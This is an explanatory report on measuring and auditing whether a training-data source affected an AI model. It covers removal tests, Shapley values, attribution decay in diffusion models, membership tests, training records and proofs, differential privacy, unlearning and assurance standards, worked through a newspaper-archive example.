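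The company should use the scores to make its test harder to pass. Before training any pairs, it can score the archive on several thousand varied queries and add the behaviours with the largest estimated effects, in either direction, to its list. Picking behaviours with scores near zero would favour the ones it was most likely to pass. It should also add some behaviours at random, because the scores will miss some effects. If removing the archive had a large effect on a randomly chosen behaviour, that would show that the company can't rely on the scores to choose the rest.

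## Sources that can replace one another

An archive can pass a well-run removal test and still have taught the model something. Take the earlier example of newspapers that carry the same agency reports, but with only two papers, the archive and a second newspaper. Either is enough to teach a model the answer to a question about an election. Let B be 1 if the model gives this answer and 0 if it doesn't:

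| Newspapers in the training set | B |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Archive only | 1 |
| Second newspaper only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing the archive alone has an effect of 1 − 1 = 0, and so does removing the second newspaper alone. Removing both has an effect of 1. More seeds or a narrower margin wouldn't change the archive's result, because its true removal effect is zero.

### Removal effects and Shapley values

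The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the joint effect among the sources. Imagine adding the sources to the training set one at a time, in every possible order. A source's Shapley value is

average over orders of [B(earlier sources and this one) − B(earlier sources)]

The archive and the second newspaper can be added in only two orders. In either order, the first one added raises B from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each has a Shapley value of one half, and the two values add up to the joint effect of 1.

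The removal effect is what would have changed if the company had left out the archive and kept everything else, so it is useful for deciding whether to renew the licence. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a payment between the two newspapers, because it gives the archive's share of the credit for what the model learned from both. *Data Shapley* (2019), which proposed using the Shapley value for training data, rejects removal effects as a basis for fair valuation.

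However, a Shapley value doesn't reveal whether two sources overlap. It is one half in each of these cases:

| How the newspapers combine | Removal effect of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 0.5 |

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a similar point about AI models instead of training data. Two models with identical responses each get a positive Shapley value, even though either could replace the other.

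A small Shapley value isn't evidence of no effect either. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) studies groups of interchangeable training examples in which any one example is enough to produce the group's full effect. In a group of m examples with a joint effect of ρ, removing any one example has no effect, and each example has a Shapley value of ρ/m. If 100 newspapers carried the agency reports, the archive's Shapley value would fall from 0.5 to 0.01 without any change to the archive.

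*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the difference between removal effects and Shapley values with a training set of eight points, which has only 256 subsets. The points form clusters, and removing a point changes the model only if that point is alone in its cluster. Every other point has a removal effect of zero but a positive Shapley value, which is smaller for points in larger clusters.

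Dividing credit this way also rewards copying. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) describes a data packager who duplicates a dataset without adding anything. The original and the copy get equal values, so the packager gets half the credit. If the packager made nine copies, the original owner's share would fall to a tenth.

In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) distinguish an example's unique information from the information it shares with other examples. Removing the example takes away only the unique part. They fit a curve to a few points, and removing one that the curve passes through exactly doesn't change the curve, although that point and its two neighbours together support the prediction nearby. An influence function also gives the point a score of zero, because the loss on a perfectly fitted point has a gradient of zero. This matches the result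 of retraining without the point, so a closer approximation to retraining would still give a score of zero.

Their own method keeps every example but replaces its target value with an uninformative one. It then gradually restores the real values, adding up each example's influence along the way. This can give examples credit for information they share, but the result depends on which uninformative values the analyst chooses.

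### Finding the overlap by removing groups

To check whether the second newspaper can replace the archive, the company can train four groups of models, one for each row of the first table. Suppose these are the average shares of political answers that favour the governing party:

| Newspapers in the training set | Share of favourable answers |
|---|---|
| Both | 52.0% |
| Archive only | 51.9% |
| Second newspaper only | 51.8% |
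| Neither | 47.0% |

Removing the archive from the full training set lowers the share by 0.2 points, well within a margin of one point. But when the second newspaper is absent, adding the archive raises the share by 4.9 points. The archive's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 2.55 points. The company could truthfully say that the archive made little difference to the model it trained, but not that a model could learn nothing from the archive.

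The 4.9-point figure compares two groups of models that both lack the second newspaper, so articles found only in that newspaper can't explain the difference. Those articles could contribute to the joint effect of 5 points, because removing both newspapers removes them too.

With ten seeds, this design takes 40 training runs for one pair of sources. In the previous section's example, testing each of 50 sources on its own took 510 runs. Testing all 1,225 pairs of those sources would take another 12,250 runs. Even that wouldn't be enough if a third newspaper carried the same reports, because removing any two would still leave one. Testing all 19,600 groups of three would take another 196,000 runs. There are about 1.1 quadrillion possible combinations of the 50 sources.

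Exact Shapley values have the same problem. According to *Local Shapley* (2026), calculating even one is #P-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) describes a common workaround, sampling random orders instead of using them all. With 20 sources, each order takes up to 20 training runs, so 100 orders could take 2,000. The standard error would still be about 0.05 for a source that adds 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest. To save compute, the method stops adding sources once performance is close to that of the full training set. It records zero for the sources not yet added, so it misses some small effects.

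Influence scores need less compute, but adding up the scores of individual examples ignores overlap between the examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of examples in a group. On six combinations of dataset and model, its estimates had a substantially higher rank correlation with the results of removing whole groups than estimates from earlier influence methods. A correction for pairs may still miss groups of three or more interchangeable sources.

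A ranking doesn't show overlap either, so its top entries may all supply the same thing. In one of Bai and Zhi's experiments, the ten examples with the highest Shapley values covered only 6.0 of the ten kinds of data in the pool, while a method that accounted for its earlier choices covered 9.7. An analyst who tests only the ten highest-ranked sources could likewise test several that overlap.

It is more practical to start with the largest plausible group, such as all 20 newspapers in a training set. If removing all of them changes the model's answers but removing either half doesn't, the two halves can replace each other. If removing all 20 changes nothing, that still doesn't show that each newspaper had no effect, because opposite effects might have cancelled out.

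The choice of groups determines which effects such a test can detect. *GUDA* (2026) estimates the effect of removing a whole group, such as an artistic style, from an image generator's training data. Its groups don't overlap, so two interchangeable sources in different groups could each appear to have no effect. The newspaper company should therefore search the training set for other copies of the archive's agency reports, and should group texts by content as well as by publisher.

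### Removing data from image generators

In the largest study of this problem, published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They asked how much a generated image would change if a particular image, person or artist had been missing from the training data.

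To avoid retraining for every removal, the researchers built each generator as an ensemble of separately trained components that each saw only part of the data. They could remove an image by switching off the components that had seen it, according to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026).

*Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Dai and Gifford, 2023) describes how to divide the data so that one image can be removed completely without completely removing any other. Each training image gets a different code listing the components that train on it, and all codes list the same number of components. With four components and two per image, there are six possible codes. Switching off components 1 and 2 removes the image that only those two trained on. The other five images are not completely removed, because component 3, component 4 or both also trained on each of them.

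The number of components needed grows slowly with dataset size. Twenty components, with ten per image, would provide 184,756 codes, more than enough for the largest training set in the 2026 study.

At each step, every component estimates the noise in the picture, and the generator removes the average of these estimates. Dai and Gifford use the same random noise to generate an image before and after switching off some components, so any difference between the two images comes from the missing components.

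However, switching off the chosen image's components also affects other images. In the example with four components, four of the five remaining images lose one of their two components. The resulting generator is therefore not quite the same as one retrained without the chosen image.

The 2023 paper measured how much this can matter using seven components trained on seven classes of handwritten digits, with each class in three components. Removing the class that a generated digit belonged to changed the digit's class 93% of the time, compared with 43% for removing a different class. Some of that 43% may be real influence, but some probably comes from having only four components left. The paper acknowledges that the method may overestimate influence.

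### The measured decline

For the 2026 study, Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on images from seven public collections. Sizes ranged from 256 to 162,770 images, according to Paul Melcher's Kaptur article *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*. For each generated image, Dai and Gifford measured the "counterfactual radius", the largest change produced by any single removal from the training data, so a small radius means no one removal made much difference.

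The radius shrank as the training sets grew, a pattern they call attribution decay. MIT reports that the decline followed an inverse power law, which has the form

radius ≈ c/nᵃ

where n is the number of training images and c and a are constants. The larger a is, the faster the decline. With an a of 0.5, a training set 100 times larger would reduce the radius to a tenth. With an a of 1, it would reduce it to a hundredth. Clubic's *Pourquoi il devient presque impossible de retrouver l'origine d'une image* gives the fit an R² of 0.85 and a p-value below 0.00001, when distance is measured geometrically. This is strong evidence of a decline, but a power law never reaches zero. Whether the radius is small enough to ignore depends on the margin.

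The decline also appeared when Dai and Gifford removed larger units. According to Kaptur, in six ensembles they removed all images of one person at a time, and in two they removed all works by one artist at a time. One generator, trained on 1,336 artworks, produced an image whose closest match was a fifteenth-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's work changed the image substantially. Removing all of Thomas Jones's work barely changed an image from a generator trained on 50,000 artworks.

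Two ensembles are enough to compare two training sets but not to establish how the influence of artists declines with size. Clubic reports a p-value below 10⁻²² for the decline in the influence of people and artists. A value that small probably comes from counting many images generated by the same few ensembles, and those images aren't independent.

The researchers tested several other explanations for the decline. A single image makes up a smaller share of a larger training set, so they repeated the analysis, removing the same share of each training set. The decline persisted, which suggests that dilution doesn't fully explain it. It also persisted when they fixed the number of passes through the data, when they tested generators that follow text prompts, and under four measures of similarity.

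To check that switching off components hadn't caused the decline, they trained 1,282 separate models from scratch and saw the decline again. Kaptur says these models were trained on small subsets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This is good evidence that the decline isn't limited to ensembles, at least for small sets of simple images. It doesn't show how fast the decline would appear in conventional generators trained on art or faces.

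This check matters because the quality of the ensembles depended on how much training data they had. MIT says the ensembles' images looked about as good as those of 24 conventional models trained on the same data, but Dai says ensembles do "very poorly" with little data. Some of the large changes seen with the smallest training sets could therefore have come from weak generators that were easily disturbed.

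### Similarity and false attributions

Dai and Gifford also tested the common practice of tracing a generated image to the training image it most resembles, by comparing these matches with the results of removal. Kaptur reports that the share of wrong matches in their tests rose towards 100% as the training sets grew. This agrees with the evidence from earlier sections that similarity is a poor substitute for influence.

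But a false attribution doesn't always mean that some other image was the real cause. In the example with two newspapers, a similarity search might trace the model's answer to an agency report in the archive. Removing the archive leaves the answer unchanged, so the match would count as false. A match to the second newspaper would also count as false, although the two copies together taught the model the answer. If most training images had substitutes, we would therefore expect a high false attribution rate.

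### The dispute over responsibility

Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, that piece didn't affect the output. If the same is true of every other piece, he told MIT, "it doesn't make much sense to attribute the output to any one of them".

For single pieces of data, this follows from defining influence as the effect of removing a piece. It doesn't follow that the pieces had no effect together. By the same reasoning, neither newspaper would be responsible for the model's answer, even though the model wouldn't give that answer if both were removed. Dai accepts part of this objection. He told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that if every artwork were removed, "obviously the model wouldn't exist".

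Some press coverage goes further than the experiments. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggests that a generator might still produce something like a Picasso after all of Picasso's work had been removed. Responding to a similar example about the *Mona Lisa*, Kaptur argues that if a generated image is recognisably that painting, the information must have come from the training data. Deleting one file doesn't remove the painting from a large collection, which also contains reproductions, crops and descriptions of it.

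According to Kaptur, Dai and Gifford offer a similar conjecture to explain the decline. They suggest that large training sets contain the same features many times, so any one image or artist has substitutes. If so, removing duplicates from a training set should make a generator's outputs easier to attribute. Meeus and colleagues' results fit this idea, since their language models depended more on a unique answer than on one with near-duplicates. A direct test would compare generators trained on equally large collections with and without duplicates.

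Memorised images are another exception. Kaptur says the study notes that commercial generators still reproduce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. At that rate, a service that generates ten million images a day would produce about ten near-copies a day. Removing one training image can have little effect on a near-copy of it if the training set contains other copies, so a test of memorisation should remove all the copies together.

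The finding also has to carry over to much larger models of a different design. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* explains that the researchers built their own models because the training data of commercial ones isn't public. Kaptur puts commercial training sets at around a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest set in the study. Averaging many components might weaken individual images' influence more than training a single model would. The decline makes it plausible that removal effects are small at commercial scale, but nobody has measured them at that scale.

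Gifford sees a use for outputs that the method can certify as unattributable. Kaptur describes the procedure as generating many images, measuring the radius of each and keeping those below a threshold. He told MIT that companies need to adopt such advances to show that their outputs aren't derived from individual people or works. Melcher objects that this presents untraceable output as a compliance achievement. The procedure also doesn't account for joint contributions, because it measures only one removal at a time.

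Other published responses mostly discuss what should replace attribution. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that the study gives reason to think attribution "will fail for interesting models", so courts and technologists will need other ways to assess copying. Melcher recommends keeping records of the data before training starts. Yavuz, an artist, points out that a company could still be liable for how it trained a model even if nobody could attribute a particular output. As of early October 2026, no rights holders' organisation appears to have published a response.

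MIT says it is an open question whether attribution decays in large language models. If redundancy causes the decay, something similar could happen with text, since newspapers also repeat one another. But the newspaper company can't learn from the study how much of its archive has substitutes elsewhere in the training set. Removing exact copies wouldn't answer that question for memorised text either. Ntumba reports that language models can still memorise sensitive information after developers have removed exact duplicates (*AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*).

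## Ruling a source out without influence scores

A company can sometimes rule a source out without scoring or removing it. The company might show that the source was never in the training data, or prove a limit on how much any group of texts could have changed the model. It might also have built the model with a way to switch off whatever the model learned from the source.

### Testing for non-membership

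Suppose the newspaper company also sells an older model from before the licence, and the newspaper suspects that this model was trained on the archive anyway. The usual tool is a membership test, which looks for signs that a model was trained on a text, such as the model assigning it an unusually high probability. The test assumes that the text was absent from the training data and rejects this only on strong evidence. If it finds nothing, the text may have been absent or the test may have been too weak to detect it, just as with a non-significant removal experiment.

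In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) tried LLM-DI, a membership test for whole datasets. They continued training Pythia-410m, a small open language model, on six billion more tokens plus some known datasets. LLM-DI detected only two of the five datasets they tried it on. An auditor who treated a failed detection as proof of absence would have wrongly concluded that the other three were not in the training data.

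Their own test, PRISM, starts from the opposite assumption, that the model did train on the dataset. It uses three models:

1. The target is the model under suspicion.
2. The reference is a model known not to have seen the dataset, usually because its training data ended before the dataset's publication.
3. The distilled reference is a copy of the reference, fine-tuned on the dataset while also learning to imitate the target's probabilities. It stands in for a target that has seen the dataset.

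Each model gives every document a score based on the tokens it found most surprising. The score adjusts each token's log probability for the average and spread of the model's predictions at that point in the text, then averages the lowest few percent. PRISM ranks the documents by score and compares the rankings:

Δ = ρ(reference, target) − ρ(distilled reference, target)

where ρ is the Spearman correlation. Models that haven't seen the documents tend to find the same ones difficult, so their rankings agree. Training on the documents disturbs the ranking, because the difficult ones become easier. A Δ clearly above zero is therefore evidence of non-membership. For arXiv papers and the original Pythia-410m, the two correlations were 0.82 and 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval for Δ of 0.23 to 0.39.

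Shetty and colleagues tested PRISM on eight datasets of 359 to 990 documents, including medical abstracts, court opinions, emails and Reddit posts. For four Pythia models that had trained on none of them, PRISM correctly cleared the datasets in all 32 cases, with p-values of 0.0002 or less. For a model that had trained on all eight, the p-values ranged from 0.113 to 1, so PRISM didn't wrongly clear any dataset. It also correctly cleared seven of eight sets of similar documents that this model had not trained on, and was inconclusive on the eighth.

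The evidence that PRISM avoids false clearances is weaker than the evidence that it detects absence. It comes from one trained model and eight datasets. PRISM made no errors in those eight tests, but even if the tests were independent, that result would be compatible with an error rate as high as 31%.

In five of the eight cases where the model had trained on the data, Δ was above zero, which PRISM treats as evidence that the data was absent from training. PRISM avoided wrongly clearing the data only because the confidence intervals were wide. For arXiv, Δ was 0.054 with 500 documents, and the p-value was 0.113. If Δ stayed the same with 2,000 documents, the p-value would fall to about 0.01 and PRISM would clear a dataset the model had trained on. This problem would be worse with an archive of 100,000 articles.

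PRISM's results also depend on the reference model. It made no false clearances with Pythia-1b as the reference, but wrongly cleared the data in six of eight cases with two smaller references. Shetty and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings by comparing versions of Pythia-410m that had and hadn't seen a set of Wikipedia articles, but an auditor of a commercial model has no such pair.

PRISM doesn't need the target model's parameters, but it does need log probabilities over the model's whole vocabulary, which only some commercial services provide. It assumes that the dataset was either entirely in the training data or entirely absent, so it can't support a claim about an archive that might have been partly included. For now, a PRISM result is better evidence than a failed membership test, but an auditor should first try the method on data that a similar model is known to have trained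 on.

### Copies that act without the source

Even certain proof that an archive's texts were not in the training data doesn't rule out reworded versions of them. A developer could have another model reword every article in the archive and train on the results. The training data would then contain most of the archive's content but none of the original articles. PRISM's published tests didn't include reworded text.

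Text generated by a model raises the same problem. If a teacher model trained on the archive and the company's model trained on the teacher's answers, the archive could have shaped the company's model through the teacher. The answers don't have to resemble the articles, since models in the hidden-preference experiments passed on traits through text that never mentioned them. A company that claims non-membership should say whether the claim covers rewritten text and the output of models that trained on the source.

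### Training records

A developer who keeps a reliable record of training doesn't need to infer from the model's behaviour whether a source was used. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) first stated in general form the problem of how a developer can convince a verifier of which data produced a model. They call a solution a Proof-of-Training-Data, a procedure by which the verifier should accept a true report of the data and reject a false one with high probability.

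In their version, the developer hands over the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier makes three main checks:

- The verifier recomputes the seed, which has to come from a cryptographic hash of the dataset. Changing a single bit of the data changes the starting weights and the data order, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
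- The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has an unusually low loss on the texts the developer says came just before it. Models briefly overfit to what they have just seen, so an invented checkpoint fails this test.
- The verifier retrains a few suspicious stretches and compares the results with the reported checkpoints.

The first two checks add about 1.3% to the compute of the original training run. The experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and Pythia models with up to a billion.

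These checks are much better at showing that declared data was used in training than at showing that nothing else was. The verifier can't test for memorisation of a text that nobody declared. Large additions are detectable because they move the parameters further than expected between checkpoints. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this by adding 50% more data of the same kind to one stretch of training, or 5% more of a different kind. But an archive of 100,000 articles with 1,000 tokens each would add only about 1% to the 8.8 billion tokens in their GPT-2 run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method "cannot yet detect copyright violations", because it misses small additions.

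Liu and Sharma (2026) address this gap in *Training Witnesses* by recording every update. For each training step, their system stores hashes of the data batch, the optimizer's state and a compressed version of the parameters before and after the step. It signs these records and links them in a chain, so that each step must begin where the last one ended. It also replays a random 1% of steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded change.

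Unlike the memorisation tests, this system reliably detected undeclared additions in experiments, at least when they were large enough for a poisoning attack. If replay is the only safeguard against extra text inside a recorded step, the chance of missing all n altered steps is 0.99^n, which is 5% for 300 steps, 37% for 100 and 99% for one. The system would almost certainly catch an archive spread over a thousand steps, but it could easily miss a single article.

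On a model with two billion parameters, recording took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. That overhead is low enough for routine use at that size, but there are no results for frontier models. The trust requirements are a bigger obstacle. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge, copy or alter an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the records. Exclusion queries, used to check whether a text was left out, are protected only when the verifier can see both the model and the training data.

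The record also begins with a known starting model, so if the company fine-tunes a pretrained model, even a perfect record of the fine-tuning doesn't rule out that the archive was in the pretraining data. The queries only find matching fragments of text, so they would miss a reworded article.

### Proofs of training

Cryptography could remove the need to trust the developer's machines. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training, in which a developer proves that a certain procedure turned a certain dataset into a certain model, without revealing the dataset or the model. If the proof covers every step from a known starting point, the model can't have been trained on unrecorded data. The developer then has to show that the archive isn't in the dataset. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to the data and the model,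 so that neither can be swapped later, and auditors then request checks on them. One such check could be a search for the archive's text.

Proving every training step takes far too much compute for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps, the length of the GPT-2 run above, would take about six months. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs less than a second per update, but for a model with only ten million parameters.

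Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by having the developer prove a finished model's loss on test texts. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The proof doesn't show which data the model was trained on. If the auditor chose an article from the archive as a test text, a very low loss would suggest that the model had memorised it, but a high loss wouldn't show that the article was absent from the training data.

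Even a complete proof of training can't show where the data came from. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that work on these proofs usually assumes an authenticated dataset. Without authentication, a developer could commit to a file labelled "web text" that contains a paraphrase of the archive, and the proof would still be valid. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the data". The auditor also has to confirm that customers are using the model that the proof covers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes separate proofs that link an output to a committed model.

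### Differential privacy

Records and proofs of training can show that a source was absent. Differential privacy limits the effect of a source that was present. A training procedure has this property, with a privacy parameter ε, if for any two datasets that differ in one record, and for any outcome,

probability of the outcome with the record ≤ e^ε · probability without it

and the same holds with the two datasets exchanged. An outcome can be anything that happens after training, such as the model giving a particular answer. The probabilities include the randomness of training. To achieve this, the developer usually limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update.

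The definition extends to groups. Removing k records one at a time changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε at each step, so removing all of them changes it by at most

e^ε · e^ε · … · e^ε = e^(kε)

If ε is 0.01 and a source has 100 records, the factor is e¹, or about 2.7. An answer that has a 1% chance without the source has at most a 2.7% chance with it. If ε is 1 and the source has 10,000 records, the factor is e^10,000, a number with more than 4,300 digits. This bound is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

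Even the factor of 2.7 is too loose for most claims of no effect. It allows an answer's probability to rise from 27% to 73%, a change of 46 percentage points. In general, the largest change it allows in a probability is

(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^(kε) + 1)

which is about kε/2 when kε is small. To guarantee a change of less than one percentage point, kε must be no more than 0.02. For an archive of 100,000 articles, ε would have to be 0.0000002. That guarantee would apply to every group of 100,000 texts in the training set, so the model could hardly learn anything that takes 100,000 texts or fewer to teach.

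The developer could instead treat each source as a single record and limit its total contribution. An ε of 0.02 would then be enough for the same margin, however many articles the source contained. But the noise would have to hide whole sources instead of single texts, and the model would learn very little from any one source. Most practical methods also let the guarantee fail by a small extra probability, δ, which grows with the size of the group too.

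The bound from differential privacy holds for every possible dataset. Unlike a removal test, it also covers what the archive would add if the second newspaper were missing, or the other nineteen. It limits what the archive adds to any combination of sources, but it can't show that the archive adds nothing.

The guarantee has to be built into training, so a developer can't add it later to a model trained in the ordinary way. Private fine-tuning limits the effect of the fine-tuning file but not of the pretraining data. An outside auditor also needs evidence that the developer added the noise. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that check this at every step, but Liang and colleagues report that such proofs can take around 100 hours even for CIFAR-10, a small image dataset.

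### Why measured influence isn't an upper bound

Panda and colleagues based f-INE's measure of influence on the mathematics of differential privacy. A differential privacy guarantee limits how easily someone could tell models trained with a record from models trained without it, for any record in any dataset. f-INE estimates how easily someone could tell apart models trained with and without one set of examples from one actual dataset.

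The link comes from privacy auditing, in which a tester checks a claimed ε by trying to tell models trained with a record from models trained without it. Suppose the tester correctly flags 60% of the models trained with the record and wrongly flags 30% of those trained without it. Under the guarantee, the first rate can be at most e^ε times the second, so e^ε is at least 2, ε is at least 0.69, and a claimed ε of 0.5 would be false.

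But this result can't show that ε is no higher than 0.69, because a better test might tell the models apart more easily. A test can prove that there is a difference by detecting it, but it can also miss one that exists. f-INE has the same limitation. It compares gradient similarities for one query, so even when μ is near zero, the archive may have changed answers to other questions, or changed this answer in a way that gradient similarity doesn't capture.

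Panda and colleagues prove that if a set of examples has an influence of μ on each of k training steps, its influence on the whole run is at most μ√k. For example, if μ is 0.1 and there are 100 steps, this bound is 1. An auditor could rely on the bound only with a guaranteed maximum for μ at each step. Differential privacy guarantees one through clipping and noise, whereas f-INE only estimates μ.

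### Models trained in parts

A developer can also design a model so that a source can be removed later. In separable training, each part of the model learns from its own share of the data, and the finished system combines the parts. If only one part was trained on the archive, the developer can compare the system's answers with and without that part. If the parts were trained independently, leaving one out gives exactly the system the developer would have built from the others alone, so no retraining is needed.

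This design is stricter than that of the diffusion ensembles, whose components shared training images. SISA, an early version for classifiers, splits the data into shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. FlexOlmo, a language model the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, adds modules trained on separate datasets to a shared public model, and users can leave out any module.

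Separable training also makes it practical to test combinations of parts, because each test requires running the model instead of retraining it. With 20 parts, the company could test all 190 pairs, which would show whether a second newspaper can replace the archive.

The separation fails if any shared part of the system was trained on the source. The public model at the centre of such a system may have been trained on copies of the archive's articles from other websites. If the company later fine-tunes the whole system on the system's own answers, what it learned from the archive can spread to the other parts. The component that decides which part to use may also have been trained on the archive.

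The main drawback is that each model is trained only on its own shard, which is 5% of the training set if there are 20 equal shards. If each model is also full-size, every answer takes 20 times the compute. To delete one text, the developer retrains only one shard's model, which is about 5% of the original work. Deleting a whole source takes little compute only if its texts are stored together. If 100 articles are assigned to 20 shards at random, any given shard has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one, so the developer would probably have to retrain almost everything.

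### Certified unlearning

For a model that wasn't built in parts, the developer can try to adjust the finished parameters to resemble those of a model retrained without the source. This kind of unlearning is certified if a proof limits the remaining difference, usually with a bound like the one in differential privacy. Under such a bound, the probability of any outcome after unlearning can differ from its probability after retraining by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ.

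For simple linear models, one way to remove a data source's effect is to move the parameters by the amount an influence function predicts and add enough noise to hide the error. This takes much less compute than retraining. But the proof that it works requires the loss to have a single minimum and limited curvature, which is not true of large language models. Removal methods for those models are usually judged by testing the model's behaviour, which doesn't prove that the source's effect is gone.

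A certificate describes the new model, so it can't show that the archive had no effect on the old one. The company would still have to compare the two models' answers and allow for the certificate's tolerance. Checking the final parameters isn't enough to show that unlearning took place. As Choi and colleagues explain, a developer can construct a different dataset and training history that lead to the same parameters.

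*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a way to predict what a model's output would have been if a given set of training examples had been removed, without producing the new model. The method does extra computation during training and stores the results for later predictions. Unlike influence functions, it includes higher-order terms, which describe how examples interact, and it has a proven limit on the prediction error.

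The limit assumes stability, which means roughly that the output isn't too sensitive to small changes in the training data. A claim of no effect is supposed to establish nearly the same thing, so an auditor would have to check stability for the model and source in question. Gunn found that it held in a few experiments with microgpt, a very small language model. The compute and storage grow with the inverse square of the error, so predicting a probability to within 0.01 would take the storage of roughly 10,000 trained models, before constants and logarithmic factors. The predictions also apply only to a single fixed seed.

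### Which meaning of "no effect" each route supports

In this table, "the source" means its actual texts, not reworded copies. A source that was never in the training data has a removal effect of exactly zero, but adding it might still have had an effect.

| Route | Not in the training data | Removal changes nothing | Removal changes less than a margin | Adds nothing to any combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
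| Failed membership test | Weak evidence | No | No | No |
| PRISM | Evidence, if its assumptions hold | Follows from absence | Follows from absence | No |
| Training record | Yes, if complete and trustworthy | Follows from absence | Follows from absence | No |
| Full proof of training | Yes, with a search of the authenticated data | Follows from absence | Follows from absence | No |
| Differential privacy | No | No | Yes, if kε and δ are small enough | Only that it adds less than the margin |
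| Low f-INE score | No | No | No | No |
| Separable training | No | Only for the trained parts and queries tested | Yes, with enough seeds | Only for the combinations and queries tested |
| Certified unlearning | No | No | Yes, if the measured change plus the tolerance is below the margin | No |
| Gunn's deletion method | No | No | For one seed, if the stability assumption holds | No |

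## What an auditor can state

Suppose the newspaper company hires an auditor to check its claim that the archive had no effect on the model's political answers. The company and its lawyers can't see the training data or repeat the tests, so they must rely on the auditor's report. Professional auditors already have rules for how much they may claim in a report and how to word it.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

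The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that auditors use in many countries. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers audits of anything other than past financial information, which can include claims about an AI model. The standard distinguishes two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of accepting a false claim to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion on the claim itself. The auditor might write, "In our opinion, removing the archive changes the answers by less than one percentage point."

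For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of error. The auditor reports only whether they came across a reason to believe that the claim is materially wrong. The conclusion usually begins "Nothing has come to our attention".

Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, calls these the positive and negative forms of a conclusion. The negative form describes only what the auditor found, though it is easy to mistake for a finding of no effect. A negative conclusion can be true even if the archive had a large effect that the auditor's methods missed.

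The reliability of a negative statement depends on the miss rate of the auditor's method. The wording is the same whether that rate is 14% or 70%, so readers can't tell how reliable the statement is unless the auditor discloses the rate.

Even limited assurance has to be meaningful, which under the standard means raising readers' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount. An auditor would have difficulty meeting this requirement with influence scores whose miss rate is unknown. The auditor would also have to investigate any warning signs, such as surprisingly high scores for a few archive articles, until they could decide whether the claim was likely to be wrong.

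For reasonable assurance, the auditor must also examine the company's internal controls. In a removal experiment, these would include the checks that kept the archive out of the comparison models. Asking the engineers whether the checks worked isn't enough.

If the first four pairs of models give an interval too wide for an opinion, the company might ask for a limited assurance report based on influence scores instead. The auditor may agree only if there is a reasonable justification for the change, and must still take the results from the four pairs into account. If the auditor can't obtain either level of assurance and a qualified conclusion wouldn't be enough, they must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

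Some expert statements carry no assurance level. The standard excludes testimony in legal proceedings, such as the estimate by Meta's expert witness that one book's influence was below 0.06%. It also excludes engagements in which an accountant carries out agreed procedures and reports the results without drawing a conclusion.

### Criteria for a claim of no effect

An auditor has to measure a claim against criteria. Under ISAE 3000, the criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the report's readers must have access to them. Brown points out that nobody can audit the claim "the system is fair", but an auditor can check whether selection rates for different groups are within a stated tolerance. Likewise, an auditor can check a claim of "no effect" only if it specifies a behaviour and a margin.

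The company's criteria could fail on several of these points. A margin on overall political slant would be incomplete if the claim also covered answers about tax. Results from a single seed would be unreliable, and a list of questions chosen because the archive barely affects them wouldn't be neutral. The standard counts omissions as misstatements, so a claim could also be misleading because of what the company left out.

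Auditors have no accepted criteria for judging most technical claims about AI. Brown describes this problem in audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission based the methodology for these audits on ISAE 3000. Auditors could check whether platforms had followed their procedures, but they had few criteria for judging how algorithms behaved. Auditors also have no settled guidance on how many outputs to sample from a system whose answers vary. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells AI audits and training, so he has an interest in auditors' standards becoming the norm, but his account of the missing criteria is plausible.

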